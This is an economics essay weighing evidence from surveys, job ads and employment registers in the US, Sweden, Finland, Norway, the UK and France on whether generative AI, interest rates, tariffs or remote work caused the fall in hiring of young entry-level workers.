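Surveys of employers suggest that AI has had modest effects. According to Ahn and Carollo, the New York Fed found that firms were more likely to retrain workers in AI-exposed jobs than to lay them off. Some firms said they were hiring less because of AI, while others wanted more people with AI skills. Retraining helps only people a firm already employs, so favouring it over layoffs is consistent with a labour market in which current staff are safe and beginners struggle.

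Executives surveyed in *Firm data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. Even a 0.7% cut could matter a lot to beginners. If it fell entirely on people aged 20 to 24, who are about 9% of the US labour force, they would lose nearly 8% of their jobs (0.7 / 9 ≈ 0.078). The forecast doesn't include a breakdown of which workers would be affected.

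*Will AI Replace Juniors?* comes closer to answering that question. In the summer of 2026, the researchers asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed extra capacity for a long time. For one randomly chosen group, the work consisted of standardized entry-level tasks. For the other, it was entry-level work that required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers then rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee.

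The managers who considered the more complex work were 0.54 points less willing to use AI. Each manager saw a randomly chosen description, so other differences between firms can't easily explain the result. It suggests that the risk to a beginner depends on the tasks an employer has in mind as well as on inexperience. For example, a graduate hired to format reports would be easier to replace than one hired to advise clients.

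Before the experiment, the managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. They expected to hire fewer entry-level employees, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers had also predicted more hiring of experienced people, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too, though the reduction was smaller than for entry-level employees. These answers are more relevant to future hiring than to the weak market of 2025, and managers have nothing at stake when they answer a questionnaire.

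Employers can also keep a junior job and change its tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings up to June 2025. The researchers found that after mid-2023, the average posting contained less work that AI can do. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39% from changes to the tasks in similar jobs. The researchers didn't observe which employers used AI, so firms may have rewritten some postings for reasons other than AI.

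### Why company statements are weak evidence

Some executives have said publicly that AI lets them hire fewer people. Hosseini and Lichtinger's early examples include a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause hiring because it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. Wang and colleagues mention similar warnings from executives at Anthropic, Amazon and Ford, but caution against treating them as systematic evidence.

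Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Investors may like to hear that a firm is becoming more efficient, and IBM, Amazon and Anthropic all sell AI. They also have reasons to play it down, because staff may resist tools that threaten their jobs and politicians may object. A company that says AI has created jobs may be trying to reassure staff and politicians.

We can't even infer from the number of such statements how many firms cut junior hiring because of AI. Suppose 100 firms cut junior hiring, ten because of AI and 90 because of weak sales. If the ten keep quiet to avoid bad publicity, and ten of the others blame AI because it sounds better, the number of firms blaming AI matches the number that cut hiring because of it, even though all ten statements are false.

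Even an honest executive may not know whether AI reduced the company's hiring of graduates. When borrowing costs rise, demand weakens and AI software improves at the same time, the company makes one decision about how many graduates to recruit, and nobody there can observe how many it would have recruited without the software.

Plans are also a poor guide to what firms later do. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that in April 2024, 78% of 804 US hiring managers told the website Intelligent that they expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. But in the researchers' own data, the number of juniors leaving AI-adopting firms fell relative to other firms. Researchers can check claims about layoffs against unemployment records, as Hyman and colleagues did in California, but no such records exist for vacancies firms decided not to open.

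## Did hiring of beginners also fall outside the United States?

Other rich countries also had remote work, higher interest rates and ChatGPT, but most did not raise their own tariffs in 2025 as the United States did. If their employers hired fewer beginners too, US tariffs are unlikely to be the main cause. According to Serôdio's *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, the junior share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, the four countries Lambert and Schindler studied. Studies from the Nordic countries, where governments keep records of every employee, differ on whether young people in AI-exposed jobs did worse than others.

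### Swedish job ads and the first rate rise

The Riksbank, which is Sweden's central bank, first raised interest rates in April 2022, and ChatGPT came out seven months later. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used this gap to test whether AI or higher interest rates reduced demand for workers. Job ads for occupations exposed to AI should have started to fall behind other ads in April if interest rates were the cause, and only after November if AI was.

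Lodefalk and colleagues collected 4.6 million job ads published between January 2020 and February 2026 on Platsbanken, Sweden's largest recruitment site. They divided occupations into four groups by exposure to generative AI, using an index that relates AI systems' benchmark results to the content of each occupation. Ads began to fall in all four groups after the first interest rate rise, so the researchers attribute the overall fall to monetary policy rather than AI.

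The decline's start date is evidence against AI as the cause, but it also fits explanations other than interest rates. Energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the post-pandemic hiring boom was ending.

The researchers also tested whether ads fell more in the most exposed quarter of occupations:

$$\ln(ads_{it}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta_1\,(AfterRise_t \times High_i) + \beta_2\,(AfterGPT_t \times High_i) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

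The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_t$ are occupation and month effects, and $High_i$ is 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations. $\beta_1$ measures how far ads for these occupations fell behind after the first rate rise, and $\beta_2$ measures any further change after ChatGPT's release. The table gives the results as percentages for the Swedish index and for the score by Eloundou and colleagues that most American studies use.

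| Exposure measure | After the first rate rise | Further change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish index | −12% | −6% (not significant) |
| Eloundou and colleagues | −2% (not significant) | −9% |

Most of the extra fall in ads for exposed occupations dates from the rate rise when exposure is measured with the Swedish index, but from ChatGPT's release when it is measured with the American score. Both effects shrink towards zero when the researchers allow for separate trends in exposed occupations. The ads are therefore good evidence that something other than AI caused the general fall, but they don't show why ads for exposed occupations fell further.

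Another result makes the 12% harder to interpret. Lodefalk and colleagues measured the change in ads for each occupation between the three months before the first rate rise and the months from May to November 2022. Its correlation with AI exposure was almost zero, but it should have been clearly negative if higher rates had hit exposed occupations especially hard. Exposed occupations may have already fallen behind before April 2022. The 12% could reflect that earlier decline because it compares the months after the rise with the whole period since 2020.

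### Young workers inside Swedish firms

Lodefalk and colleagues measured employment with the monthly declarations that employers send to the Swedish tax authority, which cover all employees from January 2019 to June 2025. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they used firm-time effects. The table shows how employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations changed between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2025, relative to other jobs at the same employers.

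| Age | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −5.5% |
| 26–30 | −4.9% |
| 31–34 | −1.3% |
| 35–40 | −0.9% |
| 41–49 | −0.4% |
| 50 and over | +1.3% |

The estimates for the youngest group stayed close to zero until the end of 2023, then dropped to −2.9% in the first half of 2024 and kept falling. In a later summary of the study, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report that nearly all of the decline came from reduced hiring. The change in departures was about a quarter as large. Swedish law generally requires employers to dismiss the newest staff first, so young workers could lose their jobs more often in any downturn, but that rule can't directly cause a fall in hiring.

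The gain among workers over 50 is weak evidence that AI helped them, because their employment in jobs exposed to AI was already growing relative to other jobs before 2022. If that trend had continued, it alone would have produced a gain of 1.9%.

The 5.5% also isn't comparable with the 19% gap in the American payroll records. About 70% of the Swedish observations are for groups of jobs in which an employer had no young workers that month, and these pull the average change towards zero. In the raw totals, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by 44% between October 2022 and early 2025, compared with 11% in other occupations.

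### How both Swedish findings can be true

A job ad shows that an employer wants to hire someone, but not who gets the job. Suppose a company fills 100 analyst jobs and 100 warehouse jobs a year, and gives 40 of each to people under 26. Higher interest rates then reduce its vacancies to 80 of each. If the proportion going to young people stays the same, the company hires 32 young people for each kind of job. But if AI now does some of the junior analysts' work, the company may hire only 24 young analysts and give the other 56 analyst jobs to older people.

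| | Analysts, before | Analysts, after | Warehouse staff, before | Warehouse staff, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Young people hired | 40 | 24 | 40 | 32 |
| Older people hired | 60 | 56 | 60 | 48 |

Job ads fall by 20% in both occupations, so they show no sign of an effect from AI. Hiring of young people falls by 40% among analysts and by 20% among warehouse staff. The comparison inside the company removes the shared 20% fall and leaves the extra fall among young analysts. In Sweden, ads also started falling earlier, in spring 2022, while young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI started falling in 2024.

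This explanation also fits the American data, in which junior and senior postings fell together while young people's employment fell behind. It works just as well if the cause is remote work rather than AI.

### Occupation codes that stop in 2023

The Swedish employment result has a serious weakness. Employers' monthly declarations don't include occupations, so Lodefalk and colleagues took them from a separate register, and the version they used ends in 2023. For later months, they used each worker's most recent recorded occupation. They left out people with no recorded occupation, whose share rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

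Suppose a bank has ten young analysts, and each year three of them turn 26 and three new graduates replace them. In 2024, the data still list the three new analysts under the jobs they held as students, such as shop assistant, so the bank appears to have seven young analysts instead of ten.

Outdated codes seem more likely to make the decline look larger, because the error moves young people from exposed jobs to less exposed ones in the data. Lodefalk and colleagues argue the opposite. The error would begin in 2024, grow over time, look like a fall in hiring and mainly affect people in their twenties, since Swedes typically graduate at 27 or 28. The measured decline has all four features. The researchers also say that missing codes explain part of the drop in the raw totals.

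They also point out that only 13% of young people who started work in 2023 were in the most exposed quarter of occupations, compared with 28% of all workers. Leaving out new entrants should therefore remove more people from the less exposed jobs. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of missing codes, but it doesn't address graduates who are still recorded under the occupation they had as students. Repeating the analysis with occupations from 2024 and 2025 would show how much of the decline is real.

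### No clear decline in Finland or Norway

In Finland, Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen applied the same comparison within firms to data on the whole population. They found no fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI, and perhaps a slight rise. To try to explain the contrast, Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's exposure measure, but the Swedish decline barely changed. They suggest that Finnish employers may have adopted AI less intensively, or that vocational training leads young Finns into less exposed jobs. The outdated Swedish codes could also explain the difference, and reweighting would not correct for them.

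Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used Norwegian register data from 2015 to March 2025 and found negative effects for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but the estimates were small and not statistically significant. When they repeated the analysis with a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT, the estimated effects for most age groups were larger than with the real date. At least part of the apparent decline therefore probably comes from trends that began before ChatGPT's release.

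More recent Norwegian data show much the same pattern. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernaes and Kostøl, 2026) tracks all private-sector employment up to February 2026, well after AI agents became available. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. For young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, the paper estimates a relative decline of about zero, with a wide margin of error.

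Finland and Norway also had chatbots, remote work and higher interest rates, so anyone who blames one of these for the American decline has to explain why it had so little visible effect in those two countries. Differences in how widely employers adopted AI might explain this, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no loss of early-career jobs in Denmark, even at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots.

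### British firms before and after the payroll tax rise

Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London studied the United Kingdom using records of 75 million periods of employment. He compared both firms and occupations, as he explains in Singh's interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (2026). Serôdio reports that eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, the firms most exposed to AI had cut total employment by 4.5%, with the largest effects in well-paid occupations and in London. Lodefalk and colleagues put the fall in junior jobs at 5.8%.

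If both figures describe the same firms and 40% of their jobs were junior, their other jobs must have fallen by about 3.6%:

(4.5 − 0.4 × 5.8) / 0.6 ≈ 3.6

The cuts would then have affected beginners only slightly more than others. That looks more like general weakness at firms that employ many software developers, bankers and consultants than like AI replacing beginners in particular. These jobs are also easy to do from home. The study measures which firms are exposed to AI, not which ones use it.

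The result does have the advantage of an early date. Eighteen months after ChatGPT's release was May 2024, almost a year before two changes that make later British data hard to interpret. In April 2025, the same month as the broad US tariffs, the British government raised the payroll tax that employers pay from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the yearly salary at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. For a graduate on £30,000, the yearly tax rose by £866:

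0.15 × (30,000 − 5,000) − 0.138 × (30,000 − 9,100) ≈ 866

That is 2.9% of the salary. For an experienced worker on £60,000 the increase was 2.0%, and for a part-time worker on £15,000 it was 4.6%. The tax therefore made beginners slightly less attractive to hire relative to experienced staff, but its effect was greatest in low-paid work.

Serôdio also blames a higher minimum wage for young people and new employment protections, which make it riskier to give somebody a trial. The pattern of job losses among young people in general supports this, because employment of 16- to 24-year-olds has fallen most in sectors with little exposure to AI, such as transport, shops and hospitality. But these changes are a poor explanation for weak hiring of graduates in software or finance, where pay is usually well above the minimum.

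*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% lower than they would have been if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. The researchers see this as early evidence that AI is replacing workers, but that quarter was also the first with the higher payroll tax and the US tariffs.

### Permanent contracts in France

In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covers more than 1,500 occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people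 aged 21 to 29.

Permanent hiring can fall without reducing the number of young people in work, because employers can offer temporary contracts instead, particularly if they are unsure whether they will need the work in two years. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending, which offsets part of the fall in hiring. France seems to have its own version of the low-hire, low-fire market.

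It is less clear that AI caused the fall. Total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. French firms also report less AI use than firms elsewhere in the euro area, according to the Banque de France's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026), which draws on a survey of 4,968 firms in 12 countries. The European Central Bank began raising interest rates in July 2022, so higher rates, like AI, could explain a fall that started at the end of that year.

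In France, the case that AI reduced hiring of beginners is strongest in computer programming. Insee (2026), the national statistics office, reported that employment in the industry had declined over the previous two years in both France and the United States, apparently mostly among young entrants, while the value of the industry's output was still rising. Weak demand alone should have reduced output too. But output can also grow with fewer beginners if experienced programmers become more productive for reasons other than AI, and programming is one of the easiest jobs to do remotely.

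### What other countries reveal about tariffs

The declines in Britain and France, and the Swedish one if it is real, began before the United States raised tariffs in 2025. Tariffs are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the longer decline in beginners' jobs. The declines abroad also count against other causes specific to the United States, such as the tax change for software development.

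The evidence is weaker on whether tariffs made 2025 worse for American graduates. To test that, economists would need to use the same measure to compare how much graduate hiring changed during 2025 in the United States and in other countries. Most of the foreign studies instead compare exposed and less exposed jobs, and the Swedish employment data end in June 2025.

Such a comparison could also understate the effect of tariffs, because trade uncertainty spread to other countries. Suppose graduate hiring fell by 10% in the United States in 2025 and by 7% in other rich countries. The difference suggests that tariffs caused a fall of 3 percentage points. But if American tariffs also made foreign exporters cautious and so caused 2 points of the fall abroad, the tariffs' effect in the United States would be 5 points.

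Canada is an especially poor comparison because it faced high US tariffs on some exports and responded with tariffs of its own. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, found that Canadian employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 both in jobs highly exposed to AI and in other jobs, though it grew less for younger workers. This is more consistent with a general slowdown that hurt young people than with one concentrated in AI-exposed jobs.

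### AI and remote work arrived everywhere together

Comparing countries helps show whether tariffs reduced hiring, because only some countries introduced them. It is much less useful for separating the effects of AI from those of remote work. Offices across the rich world closed within weeks of each other in 2020, and ChatGPT became available in most of these countries on the same day. The affected jobs are also the same everywhere, since a software developer in Stockholm can work from home and use a chatbot just as one in Chicago can.

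Countries differ in how much people use AI and work from home, but there are too few countries for a reliable comparison. France, for example, has low AI adoption, but it also differs from Sweden in its employment law, minimum wage and school system.

The more promising approach is to look at jobs within one country that people can't do from home, as Lodefalk and colleagues did with the Swedish ads. After ChatGPT's release, ads for the most AI-exposed occupations fell by another 21% among occupations poorly suited to remote work, but fell no further behind among those well suited to it. Remote work can't easily explain a fall in jobs that people have to do on site, so this result favours AI as the explanation.

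But the ads cover workers at every level, so they can't show whether employers turned away from beginners. Most highly exposed jobs are also easy to do from home, so the 21% figure is probably based on few occupations. The result conflicts with Lambert and Schindler's finding that remote work explains most of the fall in the junior share of hires. Lodefalk and colleagues didn't repeat the test with their employment data, which could have shown whether young receptionists, for example, lost ground at the same employers as young analysts.
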